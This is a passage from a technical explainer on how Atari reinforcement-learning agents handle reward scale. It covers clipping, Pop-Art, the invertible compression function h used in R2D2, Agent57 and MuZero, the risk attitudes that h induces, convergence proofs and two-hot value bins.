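Scores in both games changed little when van Hasselt and colleagues removed clipping, rising from 12,992 to 13,150 in Kangaroo and from 1,031 to 1,103 in Bank Heist. Clipping could encourage such loops, because it can make a larger reward elsewhere count no more than the one the agent already gets. But poor exploration, the 2019 paper's main explanation for Kangaroo, fits these results better, because an agent that has never reached the second level cannot learn that level's value on any reward scale.

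### Changed incentives or failed learning

Several features of the experiment make it unsafe to assume that clipping gave the agent a bad incentive wherever the 57-game comparison shows a gain, and a good one wherever it shows a loss.

The two agents differ in more than the rewards they received. Van Hasselt and colleagues removed reward clipping and error clipping together and added Pop-Art, and they published game scores for only two of the eight possible combinations of these three features. Removing error clipping could account for some of the differences in play, since error clipping makes an agent undervalue rare large rewards.

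Games in which clipping barely changes the rewards provide a partial check on whether different incentives explain the differences in score. In Enduro, a racing game, the player gets one point for each car overtaken, so clipping leaves most rewards unchanged. The Pop-Art agent scored 2,002, compared with 1,212 for the clipped agent. Because the incentives are nearly the same, this 65% difference must come mainly from something else, such as error clipping, normalization or chance. In Pong and Freeway, which also have rewards of one point, the two agents' scores were almost equal, but both were close to the maximum.

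Some of the losses look like failures to learn. The Pop-Art agent scored below the random player in Star Gunner (589 compared with 664), Wizard of Wor (483 and 564) and Chopper Command (775 and 811), while the clipped agent scored between 5,800 and 60,100 in the same three games. An agent trained on raw rewards should learn to beat random play even with a short horizon, so these results reveal little about which strategy it would have adopted once it had learned the game.

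The clipped scores also came from an earlier paper by Wang and colleagues, not from new runs alongside the Pop-Art agent. Small differences in setup can matter a lot in Atari. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, trained DQN five times per setting and found large effects from choices such as the number of skipped frames and whether losing a life ends a training episode. By default, two widely used software libraries end the episode when a life is lost, and two others do not.

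Van Hasselt and colleagues give one score per game for each agent and no measure of how much scores vary between training runs. The 100 evaluation episodes average out luck during play, but they all use the same trained network. A second network trained with identical settings could have scored differently.

The 30-minute limit also makes scores harder to interpret. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* notes that good agents never die in some easy games, such as Atlantis, so their scores grow roughly in proportion to the time allowed. If an agent survives the full 30 minutes, a higher score means only that it earned points faster.

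The descriptions of play are more direct evidence about incentives than the scores are, but they cover few games and are based on videos. Neither the paper nor the later article reports how many ghosts each agent ate or how often it destroyed a mothership. Such counts, taken over many episodes and several training runs, would show whether the behavior in the videos is typical.

### Clipping in a more advanced agent

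Schaul and colleagues compared clipped and raw rewards in a later agent based on R2D2, a version of DQN that can remember earlier screens and is trained by many copies running together. They trained the agent on each of the 57 games for one billion frames. It used neither error clipping nor a cap on gradients, which removes one of the main uncertainties in the earlier comparison.

Schaul and colleagues found that, with a single value output, the agent achieved a significantly higher mean human-normalized score with clipped rewards than with any of the alternatives, including unscaled raw rewards, Pop-Art, compressed values, and their own return-based scaling, which divides TD errors by a number calculated from past rewards and returns. They conclude that collecting many rewards regardless of size is "well-aligned with the design of many Atari games".

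The single-output agent used γ = 0.997, which leaves a reward 22 seconds away with 37% of its weight. With γ = 0.99, a reward falls to that weight in less than seven seconds. Clipping therefore still raised the mean when the horizon was more than three times as long. This does not rule out the explanation for Time Pilot, since games can last 30 minutes, much longer than either horizon.

Clipping might help partly because it shrinks the penalty an agent receives when a game's score counter resets. The counter in Asterix has only six digits and returns to zero at one million points, which produces a raw reward of −1,000,000. An agent trained on raw rewards receives that full loss, while a clipped agent receives −1. A player maximizing the displayed score would stop scoring just before the reset, but a skilled player would keep scoring if the counter had more digits.

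The higher mean also hides games where clipping is a serious obstacle. Schaul and colleagues say that clipping can make Bowling and Skiing impossible to solve. In Skiing, the player loses points throughout the run. If every loss becomes −1, the agent has a reason to finish in fewer steps but no reason to avoid large losses more than small ones.

Removing clipping is not enough to solve Skiing, though, as the lower score of van Hasselt and colleagues' Pop-Art agent shows. A new network predicts values near zero, but the values in this game are far below zero. Schaul and colleagues found that the average prediction could take 500 million frames to become accurate. When they started the predictions near the average return, the agent passed human level after two billion frames. They ran this test three times per setting, but the main comparison across 57 games used only one training run per game.

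### An agent with ten value estimates

Schaul and colleagues also built an agent that learned from both clipped and raw rewards, rather than choosing one in advance. Its network had ten outputs, called heads, each estimating action values for a different objective. Five heads predicted returns from clipped rewards and five from raw rewards. The five heads in each group used discount factors of 0, 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and 1.

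All ten heads learned from the same experience, but only one controlled the agent during each episode. A bandit algorithm, which tries several options and increasingly favors those that have worked best, chose that head at the start of the episode. It compared the heads by the raw, undiscounted scores of the episodes each had controlled.

Suppose the clipped head with γ = 0.99 averages 5,000 points per episode in some game and the best raw head averages 3,000. The bandit will then mostly choose the clipped head, even though that head never learned how many points anything is worth. The game score therefore determines which objective the agent acts on, without changing what any head is trained to maximize. The researchers also used the head with the best raw scores for evaluation.

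An agent with ten heads did much better than an agent with one head when return-based scaling balanced the heads' influence on the shared network, but only about as well without scaling. Unscaled errors typically differed by a factor of about 100 between discount factors, and by even more between clipped and raw rewards, so the heads with large errors dominated the weight updates.

Schaul and colleagues attribute a good part of this improvement to the option of pursuing clipped rewards where that leads to a higher game score. They base this on the aggregate results of the one-headed and ten-headed agents. But the agent also gained a choice of horizons and more varied experience from its different heads, and either could account for some of the improvement. Testing an agent with five discount factors but only raw rewards would have been more direct.

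### Plotting points against the number of rewards

For several games, Schaul and colleagues plotted every training episode as a point, with the number of nonzero rewards on the horizontal axis and the game score on the vertical axis. As an agent that maximizes clipped rewards learns, its episodes should shift to the right, because it gains from each additional reward, while the episodes of an agent that maximizes raw rewards should shift upward. In games without negative rewards, the slope of the line from the origin to an episode is the average score per reward in that episode.

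This makes it possible to tell a changed incentive from a failure to learn. Consider three made-up episodes in one game.

| | Nonzero rewards | Game score | Points per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped agent | 200 | 4,000 | 20 |
| Raw agent that prefers large rewards | 80 | 8,000 | 100 |
| Raw agent that has learned little | 15 | 300 | 20 |

The second agent collects fewer rewards than the first but scores more points, as expected from its objective. The third collects fewer rewards and scores fewer points than the first, and its average reward is the same size, which suggests that it has not learned to play well. A table of final scores would show only that one raw agent beat the clipped agent and the other did not.

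Some of the plotted games were chosen because they show the expected pattern, so the plots do not indicate how common it is. The plots also include exceptions. In Alien and Ms. Pac-Man, the agent could reach a higher total score by pursuing clipped rewards than raw ones.

The Ms. Pac-Man result conflicts with the simplest reading of van Hasselt and colleagues' experiment, in which the agent that saw the true value of ghosts scored more. Both findings can be correct, because the agents differed in memory, discount factor and amount of training. A policy that reliably clears pellets may survive longer, and so eat more ghosts, than one that chases them at every opportunity. It is unclear from the published descriptions whether this happened.

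### Experiments that separate scale from incentives

Another reviewer of the Pop-Art paper asked whether the method might work even better with clipped rewards and called testing this "an important experiment". Hessel and colleagues ran it two years later with their multi-task IMPALA agent. Turning off clipping barely lowered the median score when the agent used Pop-Art, but reduced it to almost nothing without Pop-Art.

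Removing clipping changes the agent's incentives in the same way with or without Pop-Art, but the drop in performance is catastrophic only when nothing else controls the scale of the updates. Most of the harm from removing clipping in this agent therefore came from unstable or unbalanced learning rather than from pursuing the wrong rewards. Clipping may still have had a large effect on behavior despite the small drop with Pop-Art, because large gains in some games and losses in others can leave the median almost unchanged.

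In *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern when they trained a separate network for each game. They trained Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a popular actor-critic method, on 57 games with three runs per setting. They compared results with and without clipping, and with and without techniques from DreamerV3, an agent designed to handle very different reward scales with the same settings.

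Ordinary PPO did much worse without reward clipping. Adding the DreamerV3 techniques recovered most of the lost performance, but the agent still did slightly worse than ordinary PPO with clipped rewards. When rewards were clipped, the techniques brought no overall improvement.

Sullivan and colleagues also tested each technique by adding it alone to PPO and by removing it from the full set. Logarithmic compression of the returns that the critic learns to predict mattered most for raw rewards. It was also the only technique whose removal hurt performance on Atari. These results again suggest that scale is the main problem.

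The remaining gap does not prove that clipped rewards are a better objective. The researchers searched for better settings for the version with all the techniques, found none, and kept PPO's defaults, which people had long used with clipped rewards. The summary scores also average over games where the two objectives favor different play. To isolate the effect of incentives, an experiment would need to keep updates at a similar scale under both kinds of reward and report the number and size of the rewards collected in each game.

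Clipping remains in use. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) trains its Atari agents on rewards clipped to −1, 0 or 1 and reports their raw game scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, says clipping is often acceptable for learning robust behavior but is not the same as optimizing the original score.

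## Compressing values with an invertible function

Pop-Art handles large scores by dividing the learning targets by a scale that it estimates during training. Pohlen and colleagues instead apply one fixed function to the action values in every game. Their agent receives every reward at full size, but its network learns compressed values, so it outputs about 199 for an action worth 10,000 points. Because the function is invertible, the agent can convert the 199 back to 10,000, which would be impossible with a clipped reward.

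### Computing a target

A raw reward and a compressed value are in different units, so the program can't add them directly. It expands the value of the next state back into points, discounts it, adds the raw reward, and compresses the result. If h is the compressing function and Q the compressed value that the network learns, averaging over everything that might follow an action gives

$$(\mathcal{T}_h Q)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,h\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} h^{-1}(Q(s',a'))\big)\Big]$$

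Pohlen and colleagues call this the transformed Bellman operator. An operator here is a rule that takes a full set of value estimates and returns a new set, which then serves as the targets. They use the function

$$h(z) = \operatorname{sign}(z)\big(\sqrt{|z|+1} - 1\big) + \varepsilon z, \qquad \varepsilon = 0.01$$

For positive z, substituting u = √(z + 1) turns x = h(z) into the quadratic equation εu² + u − (x + 1 + ε) = 0. Solving it for u with ε = 0.01 and treating negative values symmetrically gives the inverse:

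$$h^{-1}(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x)\,(u^2 - 1), \qquad u = 50\,\big(\sqrt{1.0404 + 0.04\,|x|} - 1\big)$$

| Value in points, z | Square-root part | Linear part | h(z) | Slope of h at z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 9.05 | 1 | 10.05 | 0.060 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 100 | 199 | 0.015 |
| 1,000,000 | 999 | 10,000 | 10,999 | 0.0105 |

The square root part of h is larger than the linear part for values up to about 10,000 points. Above that the linear part is larger, and as values grow further, h comes close to dividing them by 100. h reduces the ratio between 1,000,000 and 1 to about 26,000 to one, while the square root part alone would reduce it to about 2,400 to one.

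In the four-step episode with raw rewards 0, 10, 0 and 200 and γ = 0.99, the state after the second step is worth 198 points, so a network that has learned this value correctly outputs h(198) = 15.09. To compute the target for the second step, the program expands 15.09 to 198, multiplies by 0.99 to get 196.02, and adds the reward of 10 to get 206.02. It then compresses this to get a target of √207.02 − 1 + 2.06 = 15.45.

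If the current estimate is 150 points, the network's output is 12.79 and the TD error is 2.66, compared with 56.02 in points. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update raises the output to 13.05, or 155.3 points. Ordinary Q-learning would have moved the estimate to 155.6, so the two updates are almost the same if the values are stored in a table. The smaller error matters for a neural network because its weights are shared between states.

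Compression narrows the differences in scale between games but doesn't remove them. After compression, a new network's first error for a ghost worth 1,600 points is about 55, which is still 130 times the error for a point in Pong.

Compressing values also changes which errors most affect training. Schaul and colleagues point out that functions of this kind shrink large errors, leave small ones nearly unchanged, and so "shift the emphasis of learning". With a squared loss, the same small error in points adds about 115 times as much to the loss when the true value is 10 as when it is 10,000, because h is almost 11 times as steep at 10 as at 10,000.

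### Why the best action survives without chance

A game is deterministic if each action in each state has only one possible outcome. Pohlen and colleagues prove that in such a game the compressed estimates converge to h(Q\*), where Q\* is the optimal action value in points. The main step is to put h(Q\*) into the operator and check that it comes out unchanged:

$$\begin{aligned}
(\mathcal{T}_h\, h(Q^*))(s,a) &= \mathbb{E}\Big[h\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} h^{-1}(h(Q^*(s',a')))\big)\Big] \\
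&= \mathbb{E}\Big[h\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big)\Big] \\
&= h\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big]\Big) \qquad \text{(fails under chance)} \\
&= h(Q^*(s,a))
\end{aligned}$$

The second line holds because h⁻¹ undoes h. The third line moves h outside the average, which is valid when there is only one possible outcome because there is nothing to average. With several outcomes, the average of h generally differs from h of the average. The last line is the ordinary Bellman equation for Q\*.

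In a deterministic environment, estimates also converge to h(Q\*) from any starting point. Each application of the operator expands the estimates, applies the ordinary Bellman operator, and compresses the results. Over repeated applications, each expansion undoes the compression before it, leaving a series of ordinary updates that converge to Q\* for any γ below 1. Since h is increasing, the action with the highest Q\* also has the highest h(Q\*), so the optimal policy stays the same.

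The third line also holds when outcomes are random if h only multiplies by a positive constant, but a designer could get the same compression by dividing every reward by a constant.

Atari comes close to meeting the condition because the emulator is deterministic. But the network receives only recent screens, and game states that produce the same recent screens can continue differently, which has the same effect on the network as chance.

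### Gambles with gains and losses

Suppose an agent can choose between a certain 100 points and a gamble with equal chances of 250 points or nothing, after which the game ends. The gamble yields 125 points on average. After compression, the certain option is worth h(100) = 10.05 and the gamble is worth half of h(250), or 8.67, so an agent that has learned the exact compressed values takes the 100 points.

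| Option | Mean in points | Mean after compression | Converted back to points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 for certain | 100 | 10.05 | 100 |
| 250 or nothing | 125 | 8.67 | 78 |
| −100 for certain | −100 | −10.05 | −100 |
| −250 or nothing | −125 | −8.67 | −78 |

The agent treats an even chance of winning 250 points as if it were worth 78 points, so it prefers a certain 100. It would accept the gamble only if the prize exceeded about 320 points, whereas an agent maximizing its average score would accept any prize above 200. Because h is symmetric around zero, the agent seeks risk when facing losses. It prefers an even chance of losing 250 points to a certain loss of 100, although the gamble loses 25 more points on average. Any transformation other than a positive affine function changes some preferences when outcomes depend on chance.

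How the agent treats a gamble also depends on the size of the stakes.

| Certain option | Even chance of | h of the certain option | Mean h of the gamble | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.42 | 0.45 | Gamble |
| 100 | 250 | 10.05 | 8.67 | Certain option |
| 10,000 | 25,000 | 199.0 | 203.6 | Gamble |

The function is nearly straight close to zero and for very large values, so the agent is most risk-averse in between. Multiplying every reward in a game by 100 can therefore change the agent's policy, even though the policy that maximizes the raw return stays the same.

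Even the order of guaranteed rewards can matter. Suppose the agent also receives a guaranteed 1,000 points, with no discounting. If the 1,000 points come before the choice between 100 and the gamble, they are no longer part of the future return, and the agent takes the 100 as before. If they come after the choice, taking the 100 is worth h(1,100) = 43.18 and the gamble is worth the average of h(1,250) and h(1,000), or 43.75. The agent now gambles, even though each option gives the same final scores with the same probabilities in both cases.

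These figures assume a squared loss, but Pohlen and colleagues' agent uses the Huber loss, which adds its own distortion. For the gamble between 250 and nothing, the loss gradients from the two compressed outcomes cancel at every estimate from 1 to 16.3. The estimate could therefore settle above or below the certain option's 10.05, so the agent could choose either option.

### A different definition of value

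In their 2019 paper on non-linear Bellman equations, van Hasselt and colleagues treat such results as consequences of a new objective. They replace the ordinary equation with

$$v(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(r, v(s'))\big]$$

where f can be any function of the reward and the next state's value. The ordinary equation has f(r, v) = r + γv, while the transformed operator corresponds to f(r, v) = h(r + γh⁻¹(v)). An older example, which researchers used to model how people and animals discount the future, is f(r, v) = (r + v)/(1 + kv).

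Van Hasselt and colleagues argue that each of these equations defines its own value for a state. Discount factors of 0.99 and 0.999 also give the same state different values, and neither needs to equal the expected game score. On this view, 8.67 is the correct value of the example gamble under the compressed equation, just as 125 is correct under the ordinary one. Researchers already use discounting as a substitute objective because it makes learning easier, and van Hasselt and colleagues suggest that non-linear equations could serve the same purpose.

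Fatemi and Tavakoli (2022) argue in *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* that the solution of a non-linear equation has no direct connection to the return, so it is unclear what such an algorithm is good for. A discounted return is still a sum of the points the agent will collect, with known weights, but the compressed values have no comparably simple description when chance is involved, as the example with the extra 1,000 points shows.

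The nearest relatives are in economics and control theory. If U is the solution converted back into points, it satisfies

$$U(s,a) = h^{-1}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[h\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} U(s',a')\big)\big]\Big)$$

The right-hand side is a certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount that the decision-maker values as much as a gamble. In the example it is 78 points. *Deep Learning for Dynamic Programming with Recursive Utility* (2026) studies economic models with the same construction and notes that their equations usually cannot be expanded into a discounted sum.

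Howard and Matheson published an early version in 1972, which Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, restate as

$$V(s) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \mathbb{E}\big[\exp\big(\beta\,(r + \gamma V(s'))\big)\big]$$

Here the designer sets the agent's attitude to risk directly, through β. A negative β makes the agent cautious, a positive β makes it seek risk, and as β approaches 0 the equation becomes the ordinary one. Without discounting, a guaranteed 1,000 points factors out of the exponential, so it makes no difference whether the points come before or after a gamble. Pohlen and colleagues instead chose h to control the size of the targets, and the attitude to risk it produces is a side effect that varies with the sign and size of the return.

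An agent could instead maximize the expected value of h applied to its final score, but its best choice could then depend on the points it already has. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) notes this for risk-averse objectives in general. The transformed operator avoids this dependence because it uses only future points, but the agent's choice then depends on whether a guaranteed reward comes early or late.

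Delétang and colleagues measured how training agents to be cautious or risk-seeking changes their play. The agents had to cross a small grid to reach a reward of 1 while a strong wind pushed them off course half the time, and they lost 1 point for each step in the water. Cautious agents took the longest route, away from the water, and risk-seeking agents took the shortest, along its edge. The risk-neutral agent had the highest average return, partly because the most cautious one didn't always reach the goal. Their learning rule differs from the transformed operator, so the experiment illustrates the kind of loss in average return to expect from the operator, but not the size of that loss in Atari.

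### The convergence guarantee

In stochastic environments, the compressions and expansions no longer cancel, so convergence needs a separate proof. The usual approach is to show that the operator is a contraction, meaning that applying it to any two sets of estimates shrinks the distance between them by at least a fixed proportion. Applying it repeatedly then leads to the same values from any starting point. The ordinary Bellman operator is a contraction for every discount factor γ below 1.

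Pohlen and colleagues prove that the transformed operator is a contraction if

$$\gamma < \frac{1}{L_h\, L_{h^{-1}}}$$

where L, the Lipschitz constant of a function, is the steepest slope it can have. The function h is steepest at zero, where its slope is 0.5 + 0.01 = 0.51. Its inverse gets steeper as values grow, and its slope approaches 1/0.01 = 100. The product is 51, so the guarantee covers only discount factors below about 0.02, at which a reward one step away has lost 98% of its weight. The agent used 0.999.

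The agent's discount factor is higher than the proof allows, and the paper's appendix leaves this case to future work. The appendix also notes that in stochastic environments the solution might not be h(Q\*), even where the guarantee applies.

Choosing another function would not fix the proof. The product of the two constants is the ratio between the steepest and shallowest slopes of h. For the proof to hold at γ = 0.999, these slopes could differ by only about 0.1%, which would leave almost no compression.

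The condition is strict because it combines the worst case for h with the worst case for its inverse. The inverse magnifies an error most when the next state's value is very large, while h preserves an error most when its input is close to zero. Both can happen in the same target only if a very large loss almost cancels a very large expected gain.

If rewards are never negative and all estimates start at zero or above, this can't happen, and a direct calculation gives a far better bound. Suppose the best next action is worth z points. A small change in its compressed value then changes the target by the factor

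$$\frac{\gamma\, h'(r + \gamma z)}{h'(z)} \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\, h'(\gamma z)}{h'(z)} \;\le\; \sqrt{\gamma}$$

where h′ is the slope of h. The first inequality holds because h gets flatter as its input grows, and the second because √(γz + 1) is at least √γ × √(z + 1). The operator is therefore a contraction for every γ below 1, with or without chance. At γ = 0.999 the factor is at most 0.9995, so convergence may be slow, but it is certain for a table of values. The unresolved cases are games that combine chance with both gains and losses.

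The same type of proof led Pohlen and colleagues to reject a logarithm, which would compress large values much more. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (Dann and Thangarajah, 2021) reports that Pohlen and colleagues told a reviewer that the logarithm's inverse is not Lipschitz continuous. That inverse is an exponential, which gets steeper without limit, so no positive γ satisfies the condition. A square root alone has the same problem, so h includes the term 0.01z.

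This is a weak reason to prefer the square root in practice, because the proof also doesn't cover the square root with the discount factor the agent used. Returns in a game are also finite, and the slope of an exponential has a maximum over a limited range.

### Averaging in points before compressing

A later method does use a logarithm and also removes the bias that chance causes. As van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, explain, the learning rate normally does two jobs. It averages over random outcomes, and in a neural network it also averages over different states. They do the first mostly in points and the second in compressed units, with a separate rate for each:

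1. Expand the current estimate into points and move it a fraction β₁ of the way toward the target, also in points.
2. Compress the result and move the compressed estimate a fraction β₂ of the way toward it.

Setting β₁ = 1 gives the update that Pohlen and colleagues use. When β₁ is small, the possible results of the first step are close together, and h is nearly linear over short distances, so averaging after compression introduces little error.

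Suppose β₁ is 0.1 in the gamble between 250 points and nothing, with the same square-root function. When the estimate is 122 points, the first step gives about 135 or 110 instead of 250 or 0. The estimate settles close to 122 points rather than 78, so the agent again prefers the gamble to a guaranteed 100 points.

Van Seijen and colleagues prove that, when outcomes involve chance, their method converges to the true optimal values if β₁ shrinks to zero and the product of the two rates meets the usual conditions for Q-learning. Fatemi and Tavakoli extend the proof to many other functions and show that β₁ can stay constant as long as the product shrinks. They also prove that without the extra step, a function that flattens out makes estimates too low, by an amount that can differ between actions and so can change which action appears best.

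Both groups tested their methods on 55 Atari games in a version that randomly repeats the agent's previous action 25% of the time. Van Seijen and colleagues kept β₁ at 0.1, so some bias could remain. They designed the logarithm to make smaller discount factors workable, and when they tuned it on six games, their agent did best with γ = 0.96, compared with 0.99 for DQN.

Fatemi and Tavakoli found that a logarithm works poorly in games with frequent rewards, such as Skiing, because most returns fall where the function is nearly flat. They replaced it with a function that is logarithmic for small values and linear for larger ones. On a large set of games, their agent outperformed whichever of DQN and the logarithmic agent did worse, and was competitive with the other.

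### Results with Ape-X DQfD

Pohlen and colleagues tested their operator in Ape-X DQfD, an agent with several other new parts. 128 copies of the agent play at the same time and send their experience to one learner. A quarter of each training batch comes from recordings of an expert human, with 3 to 12 episodes per game. One extra loss keeps learning stable at γ = 0.999 by penalizing updates that change the value of the next state. Another trains the agent to imitate the expert's best episode.

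They trained on the 42 games for which they had demonstrations, using raw rewards and the same settings for every game. The table gives results on these games when each episode starts with a random number of idle moves.

| Agent | Games at or above average human | Median human-normalized score | Mean human-normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 32 | 231% | 1,022% |
| Ape-X DQN | 31 | 421% | 1,770% |
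| Ape-X DQfD | 39 | 339% | 1,536% |
| Ape-X DQfD, larger network | 40 | 702% | 2,346% |

The larger network scored below the average human only in Pitfall and Solaris, and it beat the expert's best episode in 34 games. With a standard network, Ape-X DQfD reached human level in eight more games than Ape-X DQN, its closest predecessor without demonstrations, but its median and mean scores were lower. Ape-X DQN had 360 copies playing, compared with 128 for Ape-X DQfD.

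In Bowling, where clipping hides the value of a strike, the standard and larger versions of Ape-X DQfD scored 216 and 211. Rainbow and Ape-X DQN, which both trained on clipped rewards, scored 30 and 18. Both versions of Ape-X DQfD also beat the expert's best score of 149, so the agent did more than copy its demonstrations. The demonstrations may still have helped it discover high-scoring throws, since DQfD, an earlier agent that also learned from demonstrations, scored 97.

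The most direct evidence that compression helped comes from an experiment in which Pohlen and colleagues removed parts of their algorithm one at a time on six games: Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye, Ms. Pac-Man, Seaquest, Hero and Kangaroo. When they replaced the transformed Bellman operator with the ordinary one, learning remained stable but scores were significantly worse.

Part of the benefit may come from how compression interacts with the Huber loss. This loss caps the gradient from large errors, so an agent learns large raw values very slowly. Compression brings more errors into the range where the gradient is proportional to the error. A comparison with an agent using the ordinary Bellman operator and a squared loss would have shown how much this matters, though the large errors might have made learning unstable.

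In another test, Pohlen and colleagues combined Pop-Art with the ordinary operator. The agent learned in some games but did significantly worse overall. They suggest that the demonstrations were the cause, because they put large rewards in the training batches from the start, before Pop-Art's running statistics had adjusted. The original Pop-Art limits this problem by updating its statistics before each gradient step, so the result may depend on the implementation.

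These tests compare ways of learning from raw rewards, and they support compression as a way to stabilize that learning. They don't show how much the agent gained by learning from the true size of each reward, because none of them uses clipped rewards. Later agents such as *Agent57* (2020) use the same function h, and Dann and Thangarajah wrote in 2021 that compression had become the dominant way to handle unclipped rewards in Atari.

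## Score handling in Atari agents from R2D2 to the present

MuZero and Agent57 both took the function h from R2D2, the version of DQN with memory that Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues presented in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2019). R2D2 trains on raw rewards. It sums them over several steps, adds the expanded and discounted value of the state it then reaches, and compresses the total with h. With one network design and one set of settings for all 57 games, it quadrupled the best earlier result. The R2D2-based agent of Schaul and colleagues later had a higher mean score with clipped rewards, so R2D2's result doesn't show that raw rewards are best for this kind of agent.

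### A smaller linear term

R2D2, Agent57 and MuZero all use ε = 0.001 in h, a tenth of the value that Pohlen and colleagues chose.

| Value in points | h with ε = 0.01 | h with ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.05 | 9.15 |
| 10,000 | 199 | 109 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,999 | 1,999 |

The smaller constant compresses large values more. It also makes the agent risk-averse over a wider range, because the linear part of h overtakes the square-root part at about a million points instead of 10,000. With ε = 0.01, an agent prefers a 50% chance of 25,000 points to a certain 10,000. With ε = 0.001, it prefers the certain 10,000, which is worth 109 on the compressed scale, compared with 91 for the gamble.

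*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced MuZero, puts the formula's linear term inside the brackets that are multiplied by the sign function. This would give the term the wrong sign for negative values, so it is probably a misprint. The *Agent57* paper puts the term outside the brackets, as Pohlen and colleagues do.

### What the equation averages and what the program averages

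The appendix of the *Agent57* paper also writes the transformed operator differently from Pohlen and colleagues. For an agent that always takes the best action, it reads

$$(\mathcal{T}_h Q)(s,a) = h\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} h^{-1}(Q(s',a'))\big]\Big)$$

This equation applies h to the average, whereas Pohlen and colleagues apply h first and then average. Applying h⁻¹ to both sides gives the ordinary Bellman equation, so the solution is h(Q\*) for every γ below 1, whether or not the game involves chance. An agent that solved it would be risk-neutral in discounted points.

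The agent can't compute the average over possible outcomes directly, because each stored sequence of play shows only one. Instead, it compresses the return estimated from each sequence and trains the network to reduce the squared difference between its output and that compressed value. Over many sequences, the output settles at the average of the compressed returns, as defined by Pohlen and colleagues' operator.

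Suppose the last action of a game earns 1,000 points half the time and nothing otherwise. The compressed targets are 31.64 and 0, which average 15.82. This average converts back to 273 points, although the action earns 500 on average. R2D2 and Agent57 would therefore prefer a certain 300 points to this gamble.

### Two values and a controller in Agent57

Agent57 also learns from an exploration bonus for reaching situations unlike those it has already encountered. The bonus is a measure of novelty within the current episode multiplied by a factor for novelty over the whole of training, which is limited to between 1 and 5. The agent's total reward is the raw reward plus β times the bonus, where β ranges from 0 to 0.3.

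An earlier agent called Never Give Up learned the value of this total with one network. Agent57 uses two networks of the same design, one for the value of the game's rewards, Qₑ, and one for the value of the bonus, Qᵢ. Since both outputs are compressed, the formula for combining them is

$$Q = h\big(h^{-1}(Q_e) + \beta\, h^{-1}(Q_i)\big)$$

Agent57 expands its game value and bonus value, adds β times the bonus value to the game value, and compresses the sum with the function h. The paper proves that this is equivalent to learning one compressed value for the total reward, though the proof relies on the version of the Bellman operator that applies h to the average.

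The main experiments used the plain sum Qₑ + βQᵢ instead. The two rules can lead to different choices of action, as in this example with β = 0.3.

| Action | Value of game rewards | Value of bonus | Sum in points | Sum of compressed values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 31.6 |
| B | 900 | 100 | 930 | 32.7 |

Adding the values in points favors action A, while adding the compressed values favors action B. Compression shrinks the large game value more than the smaller bonus value, so adding the compressed values gives the bonus more influence in games with high scores. The two rules performed about equally well on ten difficult games, and they always choose the same action when β is 0.

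Separate networks mattered more than the choice of rule. The researchers compared one network with two in an empty room of 15 by 15 squares, where picking up a coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. To maximize the game reward, an agent should go straight to the coin, but to maximize a large bonus it should avoid the coin and visit every other square. As the bonus grew, the single network had more trouble learning to collect the coin, while the separate networks remained reliable. On the ten Atari games, replacing the two networks with one lowered Agent57's average human-normalized score, capped at 100% per game, by more than 20%. Two networks also have twice as many weights, which may account for part of the gain.

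Agent57 trains 32 policies, each with its own β and a discount factor between 0.99 and 0.9999. A bandit algorithm picks one at the start of each episode and learns from the raw, undiscounted game score. Half the time, each copy of the agent that collects training data picks a policy at random. Otherwise it picks the policy with the highest value of

$$\hat{\mu}_j + \sqrt{1/N_j}$$

where μ̂ⱼ is the average score of policy j among the last 160 episodes and Nⱼ is how many of those episodes used it. The second term favors policies with few recent trials.

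Score scale is again a problem in this formula. Once a policy has been tried, the second term is at most 1, which is noticeable in Pong but negligible in a game where policies differ by thousands of points. In such a game, nearly all the exploration comes from the random picks.

For evaluation, a separate copy uses the policy with the best recent average score. This policy may be one trained with the bonus. In Hero, for example, the controller preferred a large β and a low discount factor throughout training, so a policy trained partly to seek novelty earned the most points.

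The researchers also added the controller to R2D2 without any exploration bonus, so the controller could choose only among discount factors. R2D2's median human-normalized score rose from 1,458% to 2,358%. The ten-headed agent of Schaul and colleagues could also choose its horizon, so clipped rewards may explain less of its gain than they suggested.

### MuZero's bins

MuZero plans with a learned model of the game. Given an internal state and an action, its network predicts the next internal state and the reward, and it also estimates the value of each state. In Atari, MuZero simulates 50 continuations before each move. It trains on raw rewards. To compute a value target, it adds ten steps of these rewards to the discounted value of the state that follows, then compresses the total with h.

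The network doesn't output the compressed number directly. It outputs 601 probabilities, one for each whole number from −300 to 300, and these numbers are called bins. A target that falls between two bins becomes a pair of weights, an arrangement known as two-hot encoding. The compressed target for 1,000 points, 31.64, becomes a weight of 0.36 on bin 31 and 0.64 on bin 32, so that the weighted average is again 31.64. Training reduces the cross-entropy

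$$L = -\sum_i y_i \log p_i$$

where yᵢ is the target's weight on bin i and pᵢ is the network's probability for it. The network produces one raw output per bin and converts these outputs into probabilities with a function called softmax. The slope of the loss with respect to raw output i is pᵢ − yᵢ, which always lies between −1 and 1. A target of 30,000 points therefore can't cause a larger error signal at the output than a target of 3.

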